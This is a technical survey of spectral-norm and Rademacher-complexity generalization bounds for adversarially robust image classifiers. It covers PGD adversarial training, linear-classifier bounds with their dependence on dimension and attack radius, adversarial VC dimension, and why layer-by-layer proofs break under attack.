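# Spectral-norm generalization bounds for adversarially robust learning

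## The robust generalization gap and the spectral bounds available in 2017

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee about how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. One family of bounds for neural networks depends on the sizes of the weight matrices, especially their spectral norms, which measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector. Researchers first proved these bounds for ordinary prediction. Adversarially robust learning is harder because the network must classify an input correctly even after an attacker has altered it slightly, often by too little for a person to notice. Networks trained for this task can do far better on their training examples than on new ones, and since 2018 researchers have tried to explain this gap by extending the norm-based bounds to robust learning.

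### The robust loss and adversarial training

Let f be a classifier that gives every class a score, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be its loss on an input x with correct label y. The robust loss is the largest loss an attacker can cause by moving the input a distance of at most ε:

ℓ̃(f(x), y) = max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε

The norm p determines how distance is measured. An ℓ∞ attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, while an ℓ2 attacker may make any change whose total Euclidean length is at most ε. Much of the experimental work uses an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale) on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes.

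Adversarial training minimizes the average robust loss over the n training examples. The inner maximum has no closed form for a deep network, so Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point near the image and repeats one update:

x′ ← Π[x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(x′), y))]

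The gradient is with respect to the input, so each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed ball, the projection Π brings the image back into it. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, then updated the weights on the perturbed images as if these were ordinary data.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. In its favour, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Even so, measured robust accuracy is only an upper estimate of the true value, because a stronger attack can only lower it.

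R(f) is the expected loss on new data, and R_n(f) is the average loss on the training set. R̃(f) and R̃_n(f) are the same quantities under the robust loss. The standard generalization gap is R(f) − R_n(f), and the robust generalization gap is R̃(f) − R̃_n(f).

### A gap of nearly fifty points

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) illustrates the robust generalization gap with a ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections) trained on CIFAR-10 by the PGD method, which reaches about 96% robust accuracy on the training set but only 47% on the test set. The test figure is consistent with the results Mądry and colleagues reported for their own wide ResNet, which got 50.0% against the seven-step attack it had trained on and 45.8% against a twenty-step one. The same network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images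 correctly. When trained on clean images alone, the architecture reached 95.2% on clean test images, so its standard generalization gap was at most about five points.

The size of the gap depends on the attacker and on when training stops. In *robust overfitting*, robust test accuracy peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust training accuracy keeps rising. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 runs at ε = 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 and finds the effect much milder at the smallest radius. Any explanation of the gap must therefore allow it to grow with ε.

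Later methods have narrowed the gap. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, report a gap of about 20 points for the improved training recipes of 2020 and 2021, from roughly 80% robust accuracy in training to 60% in testing. The most recent measurements come from Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, who trained the same wide ResNet with eight robust training methods, not including plain PGD training, and attacked it with ten PGD steps.

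| Dataset | ε | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2.9 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 8.7 | 19.7 |

A classifier can have a small robust generalization gap and still perform poorly. On CIFAR-10, the eight methods score between 56% and 62% on perturbed test images, and adding their gaps to these scores gives robust training accuracies of only 64% to 68%. The 2018 figures were 96% in training and 47% in testing, so training accuracy has fallen by around thirty points and test accuracy has risen by nine to fifteen. The networks and attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the narrowing seems to come from fitting the training set less closely.

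Robust test accuracy remains well below clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 CIFAR-10 models published from 2018 to 2024 and found a mean accuracy of 53.4% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. The top entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, reaches 73.7%. Another entry scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but dropped to 73.1% when evaluators tried an attack adapted to its design. Such scores are upper estimates because a stronger attack can lower them. Neither source gives training accuracies, so the generalization gap of the strongest models can't be calculated from them.

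### From the gap to Rademacher complexity

A single network fitted to a single sample is hard to analyse, because the sample has shaped the network. The usual way round this is to bound the gap for every function in a class at once, including whichever one training happens to select. How large that bound must be depends on how flexible the class is, and Rademacher complexity measures flexibility by the ability to fit noise. For a class H of functions h(x, y) and a sample S of n examples,

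R_S(H) = E[sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i, y_i)]

where each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the rest. A class with only one function has complexity 0, since the random signs cancel on average. Take instead the two constant functions +1 and −1, on two examples. When the signs agree, which happens half the time, one of the constants matches both and the supremum is 1. When they disagree, both constants give 0. The complexity is 1/2, and for larger n it shrinks like 0.8/√n. At the other extreme, a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1 however large n is.

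For a loss with values between 0 and C, the theorem that connects this quantity to the gap says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + 2 R_S(H) + 3C √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where H is the class of losses (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y). As Yin and colleagues note, the complexity is also, up to constants, a lower bound on the largest gap in the class, so little is lost in this step if the worst member of the class is what matters. A particular trained network may do much better than the worst member.

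The theorem requires only that the loss be a bounded function of the example (x, y). The robust loss is such a function, since the maximum over x′ is part of its definition and it has the same range as the ordinary loss. The same inequality therefore holds with R̃, R̃_n and the class H̃ of robust losses in place of R, R_n and H. The Rademacher complexity of H̃ is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity (ARC), so bounding the robust gap this way reduces to bounding ARC.

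The observed gap in the 2018 figures is 0.49. If each error counts as a loss of 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02. Then, except with probability at most 0.01 over the sample, 2 R_S(H̃) must be at least about 0.47, and any class chosen in advance that contains the trained ResNet must have an ARC of at least about 0.23. A correct bound for that network therefore cannot be small, but it should be large for the right reasons and smaller for networks that generalize better.

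The supremum can rarely be computed directly for deep networks, but covering numbers can be used to bound the complexity. The covering number N(ζ) of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within distance ζ of one of them, where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the sample. For example, the class of constant functions with values between 0 and 1 has N(0.1) = 5, because every value in that range is within 0.1 of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. For losses between 0 and 1, Dudley's integral turns covering numbers into a bound on complexity: R_S(H) is at most 4a + (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(ζ)) dζ, where ζ runs from a to 1 and a > 0 is chosen to minimize the bound.

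### Margins and spectral norms

The margin of a classifier on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If an image of a cat gets 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −1.0 for ship, its margin is 0.5. A negative margin means the classifier is wrong. The robust margin is the smallest margin an attacker can produce with an allowed perturbation. If one such perturbation changes the cat image's scores to 1.7 for cat and 1.8 for dog, the robust margin is at most −0.1, and the classifier gets the perturbed image wrong even though it gets the clean one right.

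The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. A diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 1 stretches vectors along its first axis by a factor of 3 and no vector by more, so its spectral norm is 3. Two other norms sum over the whole matrix. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is √10 for this matrix. The (2,1) norm ‖W‖₂,₁, defined here as the sum over units of the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights, is 4.

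A ReLU network with L layers has weight matrices W_1, …, W_L. The ReLU activation replaces negative values with zero, so it never increases the distance between two vectors. If two inputs are a Euclidean distance r apart, their outputs differ by at most r · ∏‖W_i‖, where ‖W_i‖ is the spectral norm of W_i, and their margins differ by at most twice that. The product of spectral norms therefore limits the effect of a perturbation of known length, which is a good reason to expect it in a theory of robust learning too.

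### The two bounds of 2017

Both bounds concern the ordinary loss. Let B be an upper bound on the Euclidean norm of the inputs, and let m be the width, meaning the largest dimension of any layer, including the input. For γ > 0, let M(γ) be the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ. Each bound holds with high probability for all weights at once.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that the probability of error on a new example is at most M(γ) plus a term that, up to logarithmic factors and a small term for the failure probability, has the size

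(B / (γ√n)) · ∏‖W_i‖ · (Σ_i (‖W_i‖₂,₁ / ‖W_i‖)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The product and the sum form the spectral complexity of the network. The proof constructs a cover of the possible outputs one layer at a time. Each later layer magnifies the approximation error by at most its spectral norm, and Dudley's integral turns the resulting covering number into a generalization bound. The bound depends on the margin because the proof replaces the error count with a ramp that falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin γ. The ramp falls at a rate of 1/γ, so a small γ can magnify differences between the outputs of two networks.

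Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by another road. Their extra term, again up to logarithms and the failure probability, has the size

(B / (γ√n)) · L√m · ∏‖W_i‖ · (Σ_i ‖W_i‖F² / ‖W_i‖²)^(1/2)

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to predictors drawn at random, and they grow with the distance between the learned distribution over weights and one chosen before seeing the data. The proof adds Gaussian noise to the trained weights, shows that noise up to a certain size will probably change no output by more than γ/4, and computes the distance term for noise of that size.

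The two results appeared within weeks of each other, and at first neither bound was always better. The first version of the covering bound used the sum of the absolute values of all weights instead of the (2,1) norm, which made it worse than the PAC-Bayes bound for dense matrices and better for very sparse ones. Bartlett and colleagues then switched to the (2,1) norm, and Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the revised bound is always at least as good as theirs. The PAC-Bayes proof remained appealing because it is shorter and one can change the noise or the starting distribution without redoing the rest.

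Both bounds depend heavily on structure in the weights. Consider five layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, n = 50,000, and the favourable case in which B · ∏‖W_i‖ / γ equals 1. If each matrix is orthogonal, so that it stretches all directions equally, both expressions come to 50 before constants and logarithms. If each matrix has rank one with its weight spread evenly over the units, they come to about 1.6. Because they bound a probability, even 1.6 gives no guarantee. A classical bound based on the network's VC dimension, which grows with the number of layers and parameters and ignores the values of the weights, gives about 22 in either case. As Neyshabur and colleagues observed, the norm-based bounds improve on it only when the matrices have some structure, such as low rank. The example suggests that these bounds are much more useful for comparing networks than for their absolute values.

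### Why the margin has to divide the norms

Both bounds divide the product of spectral norms by the margin γ, and neither quantity is very informative alone. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 4 makes every score four times as large but leaves every prediction unchanged. If the margin was 0.5 and the product of spectral norms was 10, they become 2 and 40, and their ratio is still 20. The correction factors also stay the same, because each depends only on the ratio of two norms of the same matrix.

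A bound that contained the margin but not the norms would fail when the weights were rescaled. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a hypothetical bound of size BL√m / (γ√n). Scaling up the weights would raise γ without limit and shrink this bound towards zero for any network that fits its training data, including one that has memorized random labels. A bound that contained the norms but not the margin would also fail, because scaling down the weights would reduce any classifier's measured complexity without changing its mistakes.

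Training itself changes the scale, so this matters in practice. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the difference between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing by the margin removed the growth. The raw margins looked much alike for true and random labels. Once divided by the spectral complexity and the scale of the data, they separated clearly, with the random labels showing up as the harder problem. (The plots used the earlier version of the complexity, and the newer one made a negligible difference.)

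In the same paper, Bartlett and colleagues added uniform noise of scale 0.15 to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins. This flipped 5.86% of the labels, against 0.04% for images with high margins, and they asked whether their bounds could suggest a defence against attacks. Random noise is a much weaker attack than PGD. A natural goal for the robust loss is a bound of the same form, with robust margins in place of ordinary ones and an added term that depends on ε. The 2017 proofs do not directly give such a bound, because they compare networks on a fixed set of inputs, and the worst-case inputs change with the weights.

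## Linear classifiers, 2018 to 2020: where input dimension and perturbation radius enter

For a linear classifier, a one-line formula shows how the worst-case input depends on the weights, whereas no such formula is known for deep networks. In 2018, researchers used it to calculate how much an attack adds to the complexity. The added term depends on both the perturbation radius ε and the input dimension d. It is fairly small for images of ordinary size, which suggests that this term alone will not explain the robust gap.

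### The worst perturbation

Take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, the sum of w_j x_j over the d pixels. The margin in this setting is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. Changing pixel j by δ_j changes the margin by y w_j δ_j. An ℓ∞ attacker can choose every δ_j separately, so the best attack moves each pixel by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. Pixel j then costs the classifier ε|w_j|, and summing over the pixels gives

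robust margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. With weights (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the attacker can lower the margin by 0.7, and by the same 0.7 on every image, because the penalty doesn't depend on x.

Other attack norms work the same way. An ℓp attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖p*, where p* is the dual exponent, defined by 1/p + 1/p* = 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so an ℓ2 attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖2.

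The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the robust loss is the ordinary loss evaluated at the robust margin. By the standard contraction lemma, if the loss changes at most κ times as fast as the margin, the complexity of the robust losses is at most κ times that of the robust margins. For the ramp loss of the previous section, κ is 1/γ. It is therefore enough to bound the complexity of the class F̃ of robust margins and compare it with that of the class F of ordinary margins.

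### How the ℓ1 norm turns into √d

Suppose the class contains every w with Euclidean norm at most W. Without an attacker, the w that best matches the random signs points along the random sum Σ σ_i x_i (the labels only flip signs, so they drop out), and

R_S(F) = (W/n) · E‖Σ σ_i x_i‖₂ ≤ WB/√n

The inequality holds because the average squared length of the random sum is Σ‖x_i‖₂², which is at most nB² regardless of the dimension.

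With an attacker, let u = Σ σ_i y_i x_i and v = Σ σ_i. Multiplying each robust margin by its random sign and adding up gives

R_S(F̃) = (1/n) · E[sup over w of (w·u − εv‖w‖₁)]

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so one can treat the two parts separately. The part with w·u gives the ordinary complexity again. In the other part, a positive v makes w = 0 the best choice and the supremum is zero. A negative v favours the largest possible ℓ1 norm. Among vectors of Euclidean length W that maximum is W√d, and the vector that attains it has d weights of equal size W/√d. Since v is a sum of n random signs, its average absolute value is at most √n, and only the negative half counts. The second part therefore averages at most εW√d · √n/2, and dividing by n gives

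R_S(F̃) ≤ R_S(F) + εW√d / (2√n)

So √d is the largest possible ratio between the ℓ1 norm, which the attacker exploits, and the Euclidean norm, which the class bounds. If the class bounds the ℓ1 norm by W instead, the same argument gives an added term of εW/(2√n), which does not contain d. The ordinary term also changes, and for pixel values between −1 and 1 it is at most W√(2 log(2d)/n), where d appears only inside the logarithm.

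An ℓ1 constraint helps when a classifier that relies on relatively few pixels can fit the data. A classifier that spreads its weight evenly over all pixels has an ℓ1 norm √d times its Euclidean norm, so a class that includes it needs a W that is √d times larger than under a Euclidean constraint, which reintroduces the √d term.

Yin and colleagues proved the upper bound with a constant of 1 where the argument above gives 1/2. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, found a very similar bound at the same time. They limited the Euclidean norm of the weights to M₂ and the dual norm separately to M*, and obtained M₂B/√n + εM*/(2√n). Khim and Loh concluded that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization, while Yin and colleagues stressed an unavoidable dependence on dimension. The two results are consistent, because the dimension appears only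 when the dual norm has no separate limit and must be bounded using the Euclidean norm.

### The matching lower bound

An upper bound could be loose, so Yin and colleagues also looked for a lower one. The neatest proof is in Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. Flipping all the random signs at once changes u to −u and v to −v but leaves the probabilities alone, and the class contains −w whenever it contains w. The expected supremum of w·u − εv‖w‖₁ is therefore equal to the expected supremum of w·u + εv‖w‖₁. Averaging the two expressions cancels the attack term and leaves at least the ordinary complexity. A similar average cancels w·u and leaves at least the attack term. Together,

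max{ R_S(F), εW√d / (2√(2n)) } ≤ R_S(F̃)

This is the basis for the claim that robust complexity is never lower than ordinary complexity. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4, so they determine the robust complexity of linear classifiers up to a small constant.

(The original proof by Yin and colleagues contains a slip. One line sets the supremum of w·u − a‖w‖₁ equal to W times the norm of u − a·sign(u), which is too large when a exceeds an entry of |u|. With d = 1, W = 1, u = 1 and a = 2, the supremum is 0 and the formula gives 1. The averaging argument doesn't need that line, so the theorem stands.)

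The lower bound applies to robust margins, and the contraction lemma carries only upper bounds over to losses. The claim that learning is harder under attack can therefore fail for ARC, which was defined earlier as the complexity of the robust losses. Suppose ε is larger than anyone would use in practice, so that the attacker can turn every training image completely black. Every classifier then has a robust margin of at most 0 and a ramp loss of 1 on every example. The class of robust losses contains only one function and has complexity 0, although the ordinary losses still have positive complexity.

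A lower bound on complexity rules out a better guarantee for the whole class, but it implies little about any one trained model. The class always includes w = 0, which has no generalization gap, and classifiers whose ℓ1 norm is far below W√d, which training may well select. Comparing R_S(F̃) with R_S(F) also does not show that a given classifier has a larger robust gap than ordinary gap, since different classifiers may attain the two suprema.

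### Matching the weight norm to the attack norm

Awasthi and colleagues extended the result to an ℓp attacker and weights with ℓr norm at most W, for any p and r of at least 1. The penalty is now ε‖w‖p*, so the proof needs the largest value of ‖w‖p* among vectors with ‖w‖r ≤ 1, which is

max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p))

This factor replaces √d in both the upper and the lower bound. Its values for d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32 × 32 colour image, show how much depends on the pairing:

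| Attack | ℓ1 weights | ℓ2 weights | ℓ∞ weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |

For a linear classifier with bounded Euclidean weight norm, the generalization bound under ℓ2 attacks has no dimension factor, so high dimension does not by itself make robust learning harder. A dimension factor appears when the weight vector w can be small in the norm the learner controls but large in the dual of the attack norm.

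Awasthi and colleagues advise regularizing with an ℓr norm where r is at most p*, which for an ℓ∞ attack leaves only r = 1. Their lower bound shows that any larger r brings in a power of d. However, limiting the ℓ1 norm to W allows a much smaller set of classifiers than limiting the Euclidean norm to W.

### The size of the term for CIFAR-sized images

With d = 3,072, ε = 8/255, n = 50,000, W = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, ε√d is about 1.74. If the root-mean-square pixel value is about one half, an image has a Euclidean norm of about 28. The ordinary complexity is then at most 28/√50,000, or 0.125. The attack adds at most 1.74/(2√50,000), or 0.004, which is about 3% of the ordinary term, or 6% with the constant of Yin and colleagues.

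The ratio does not depend on the resolution because, for a fixed typical pixel value, the norm of an image also grows like √d. The dimension cancels, leaving ε divided by twice the typical pixel value. The √d in the theorem is a concern only when the norm of the images stays fixed as the dimension rises.

The same quantity matters much more for the training loss. In this example, an attack can lower every margin by up to 1.74, and more data doesn't reduce that. The complexity term is smaller by a factor of 2√n, or about 450. Khim and Loh's bound for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), separates the two effects. The attack adds εM*/√n to the generalization term. It also adds ε‖w‖p* to the training term, multiplied by the fraction of training examples whose robust margin is below 1, so this second addition is zero when every robust margin is at least 1.

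The attack could still widen the gap indirectly. A learner whose robust margins are positive but below γ can raise them to γ by scaling up the weights, and the larger W increases both the ordinary term and the attack term. In this example, a 10% increase in W would raise the bound by more than the entire term containing ε, so the norms of adversarially trained weights are at least as interesting as the explicit dependence on the radius.

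### Experiments on ℓ1 regularization and dimension

Yin and colleagues tested two predictions on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. With ten classes, the attacker only has to raise one wrong class's score above the right one's, and the margin over class k falls by ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁. Because this formula is exact, the experiments on linear classifiers could use the true worst-case images instead of approximating them with PGD. Their bound for K classes has the same dimension factor as the two-class bound, and its attack term grows like K^(3/2).

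For the first experiment, they drew only 1,000 training images at random to make the gap easy to see, and minimized the average robust cross-entropy loss plus λ‖W‖₁, where W is now the whole weight matrix. They ran this ten times for each combination of ε and λ, with a fresh sample each time. The robust generalization gap fell as λ increased. They then used PGD and the same kind of penalty to train a four-layer ReLU network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on the full MNIST training set. The gap was again smaller for larger λ.

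Both results agree with the theory but are weak evidence for it. Almost any strong regularizer shrinks the generalization gap, partly by making the training set harder to fit. A comparison with a Euclidean penalty would have tested the mismatch between norms directly, but the experiments don't include one. The plots also show only the gap, so we can't tell from them whether robust test accuracy improved.

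In the second experiment, Yin and colleagues set λ to zero and varied the dimension. The original images have d = 784. The smaller version, with d = 196, replaces each 2 × 2 patch with one pixel equal to the square root of the sum of the four squared values. The larger version, with d = 3,136, replaces each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. Both operations preserve the Euclidean norm of every image, so the ordinary term stays the same while √d goes from 14 to 28 to 56. As predicted, the robust gap grew with the dimension.

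Enlarging the images, however, has the same effect as doubling the attack radius. If a linear classifier gives an original pixel of brightness a the weight w, the equivalent classifier on the enlarged images gives each of the pixel's four copies, of brightness a/2, the weight w/2. The contribution to the score is still 4 · (w/2) · (a/2) = wa, but the ℓ1 norm of the four weights is 2|w|, so an attack of radius ε can change the score by exactly as much as an attack of radius 2ε on the original. No other choice of the four weights that keeps the score the same can reduce this effect. The comparison between 784 and 3,136 dimensions therefore confirms that the gap grows with ε relative to pixel brightness, but it is not separate evidence about dimension.

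### A different measure of complexity that does not increase

The VC dimension is another way to measure whether an attack makes linear classifiers harder to learn. It is the largest number of points on which a class of classifiers can produce every possible labelling. For linear classifiers with a constant term, it is d + 1, where d is the input dimension. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, defined an adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers under attack. They proved that the adversarial VC dimension of linear classifiers is still d + 1 for any ℓp attack of finite radius.

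The proof starts from the distance between an example and the decision boundary, measured in the attack norm. With a constant term b, this distance is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖p*, which is negative for examples on the wrong side. Rescaling the classifier so that ‖w‖p* = 1 changes no prediction and makes the distance a linear function of the d + 1 numbers in w and b. A classifier withstands the attack on an example exactly when this distance is greater than ε. The attack therefore only moves the threshold from 0 to ε, and a dimension count shows that every pattern of success and failure is possible on at most d + 1 examples. The proof reaches this limit with d + 1 points that the class can label in every way, spread so far apart that an attack of radius ε makes no difference.

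A VC bound has to hold for every distribution of inputs and doesn't account for the size of the weights, so it depends on the full input dimension d even without an attacker. In the CIFAR-sized example, √((d + 1)/n) is already 0.25 before constants and logarithms. The norm-based bound doesn't depend on d without an attacker, so an attack can introduce that dependence. Yin and colleagues objected that the VC result cannot explain why robust generalization is hard in practice. The objection is fair, since the VC guarantee is the same with and without an attacker. But an unchanged guarantee doesn't show that the actual generalization gap is unchanged, and Cullina and colleagues themselves point to work on mixtures of Gaussians where robust learning needs more data.

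Their paper also includes a class that an attack does make harder to learn. Its inputs are the points of a d-dimensional integer grid, and each classifier labels one grid point, its special point, +1 and all others −1. The VC dimension is 1, because no classifier can label two points +1. When an ℓ∞ attacker can move inputs by up to 1, the adversarial VC dimension is at least d. The proof uses d examples labelled −1, where example i has −1 in coordinate i and +1 everywhere else, and the classifiers whose special point has only zeros and ones as coordinates. The attacker can move example i onto the special point, causing an error, exactly when coordinate i of that point is 0. The 2^d choices of special point therefore produce all 2^d possible patterns of errors on these examples. The result for linear classifiers thus depends on their geometry and does not carry over to networks automatically.

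### A lower bound for networks

The linear lower bound does carry over. Yin and colleagues considered all ReLU networks of a given architecture in which the product of spectral norms is at most s, under an ℓ∞ attack. They proved that the complexity of the robust margins is at least

c · s · (‖X‖F / n + ε√(d/n))

where X is the matrix whose columns are the training images and c is a universal constant. The proof uses the fact, due to Bartlett and colleagues, that such a class contains every linear function w·x with ‖w‖₂ ≤ s/2. Two hidden units can compute max(w·x, 0) and max(−w·x, 0), later layers can pass them on, and the last layer can subtract one from the other to recover w·x. The product of spectral norms in this construction is 2‖w‖₂, hence the s/2. Since the class contains these linear functions, its complexity is at least theirs.

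An upper bound for the robust loss that relies on spectral norms therefore cannot avoid the term ε√d. Limiting the (2,1) norms as well, as the 2017 covering bound does, would not help much, because the networks in this construction have small (2,1) norms relative to their spectral norms. The term ε√d is the Euclidean length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε, and ‖X‖F/√n is the root-mean-square length of the clean images, so the lower bound has the same form as an ordinary bound for images that are longer by ε√d. For CIFAR-sized images, the length would be 29.7 instead of 28. If an upper bound of the same form were true, the attack would again increase the bound by only a few percent for networks with given norms and margins.

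Proving such an upper bound is much harder, because the linear argument depends on a penalty that is the same for every image. With even a single ReLU unit, the penalty varies. The unit's output cannot fall below zero, so the attack changes the output for an image with a large positive w·x but not for one with a strongly negative w·x. Awasthi and colleagues could still write down the attacked output of one unit and bound its complexity, with the same dimension factor as for a linear classifier. In a network with many units and layers, the best perturbation depends on which units are active, and the attack can switch them on or off. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the deep case to the lack of a formula for the attacked output. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by proving an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and a substitute loss.

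## First bounds for deep networks, 2018 to 2021: substitute losses and assumed attacks

Standard proofs for deep networks work through the layers one at a time and treat the input to each layer as fixed. They do not carry over to the robust loss, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights of every layer. From 2018 to 2021, some researchers avoided this problem by replacing the robust loss with a surrogate that needs no search over perturbations. Others assumed that the attacker follows a particular algorithm. Both approaches produced theorems for networks, but none bounds the robust generalization gap itself.

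### Where layer-by-layer proofs break

Suppose a network takes a two-pixel image (a, b) and has two hidden units, u = max(a + b, 0) and v = max(a − b, 0). An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 wants to lower the network's score on the image (1, 0). If the last layer outputs u alone, the best attack changes the image to (0.9, −0.1), which gives u = 0.8 and v = 1.0. If it outputs v alone, the best attack changes the image to (0.9, 0.1), which gives u = 1.0 and v = 0.8. The first layer is the same in both cases, but the last layer receives different inputs because the best attack depends on the last layer's weights.

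This dependence defeats a common proof technique called layer peeling. Let H_L be a class of L-layer networks with one output. Write each network as h(x) = W_L ρ(h′(x)), where ρ is the ReLU and h′ is the network formed by the first L − 1 layers, and suppose that ‖W_L‖F is at most a_L. Without an attacker, the argument in outline is

R_S(H_L) = E[sup (1/n) Σ σ_i W_L ρ(h′(x_i))]

≤ a_L · E[sup ‖(1/n) Σ σ_i ρ(h′(x_i))‖]

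≤ 2a_L · E[sup (1/n) Σ σ_i h′(x_i)] = 2a_L · R_S(H_{L−1})

The first inequality removes the last weight matrix, and the second removes the ReLU but introduces a factor of 2. This leaves the complexity of networks with one fewer layer on the same images. Repeating both steps until only a linear classifier remains gives a bound proportional to 2^L · B · ∏a_i / √n, and a refined argument reduces 2^L to √L.

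Now let x_i*(h) be the worst-case version of image i for the network h. Xiao and colleagues show that the same steps under attack lead to

2a_L · E[sup (1/n) Σ σ_i h′(x_i*(h))]

The next induction step requires h′(x_i*(h′)), the shorter network evaluated on its own worst-case images. But the attacker chose x_i*(h) to damage the full network, and these images generally differ from x_i*(h′). Although W_L has been factored out of the expectation, x_i*(h) still depends on it. The supremum therefore depends on W_L too, and the induction cannot continue.

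The proofs of the two spectral bounds of 2017 run into the same problem, because the attacked images depend on the network's weights. In the covering proof, each layer's outputs would change with the later weights, and in the PAC-Bayes proof, the attacker would give the network and its noisy copy different images.

### Substitutes that are at least as large as the robust loss

Khim and Loh made the worst case easy to write down by giving the attacker more freedom than it really has. Their tree transformation treats every path from a first-layer unit to the output separately and allows a different perturbation on each. The attacker shifts the input of the first-layer unit by ε times the dual norm of that unit's weights, up or down depending on the signs of the later weights on the path. Because the activation functions are nondecreasing, these shifts together are at least as bad for the classifier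 as any single perturbation of the image.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the last layer outputs u + v. As long as both units are active, this equals 2a, so the real attacker can lower the score only from 2 to 1.8. The tree transformation lowers u and v to 0.8 each and gives 1.6, although no single perturbation achieves both. Calculating the lowest and highest possible values of each hidden unit and passing these ranges forward gives the same number, so the transformation does not take much computation. However, the ranges can become very loose in a deep network, because they are calculated as if the inputs to each layer could vary independently, even though they all come from the same image.

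The transformed networks contain no maximum over perturbations, and Khim and Loh bounded their complexity by

∏_{i≥2} ‖W_i‖∞ · (B‖W_1‖F + ε · max_j ‖w_j‖p*) · (√(2(L−1) log 2) + 1) / √n

Here w_j is the vector of incoming weights of first-layer unit j, and ‖W_i‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit of layer i. This sum can be up to √m times the spectral norm. The term with ε has the same form as for a linear classifier. For CIFAR-sized images with the values used earlier (ε√d = 1.74 and B = 28), the ε term adds at most about 6% to the term with B. Most of the attack's effect on the bound therefore comes through the transformed network's average training loss.

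Yin and colleagues used a different substitute loss for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and an ℓ∞ attacker. The attacked score depends on which hidden units are active and on the direction in which each pixel moves, and checking every combination is infeasible. A semidefinite relaxation, which other researchers had developed to certify networks, replaces these discrete choices with a search over matrices that takes polynomial time. The resulting penalty is at least as large as the damage any real attack can do.

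As with linear classifiers, the penalty depends on the weights and on ε but not on the image. If b₁ bounds the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights, and b₂ bounds the (2,1) norm of the second layer, the attack adds 2εb₁b₂ / (γ√n) to a spectral bound of the 2017 type. The input dimension doesn't appear explicitly, but b₁ can grow with it. With 784 pixels, 100 hidden units and an average absolute weight of 0.01, b₁ has to be at least 784. The penalty must also be large enough for the most vulnerable image, because it is the same for every image.

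Let R̂(f) be the expected substitute loss and R̂_n(f) its training average. For both substitutes the argument has the form

R̃(f) ≤ R̂(f) ≤ R̂_n(f) + complexity term

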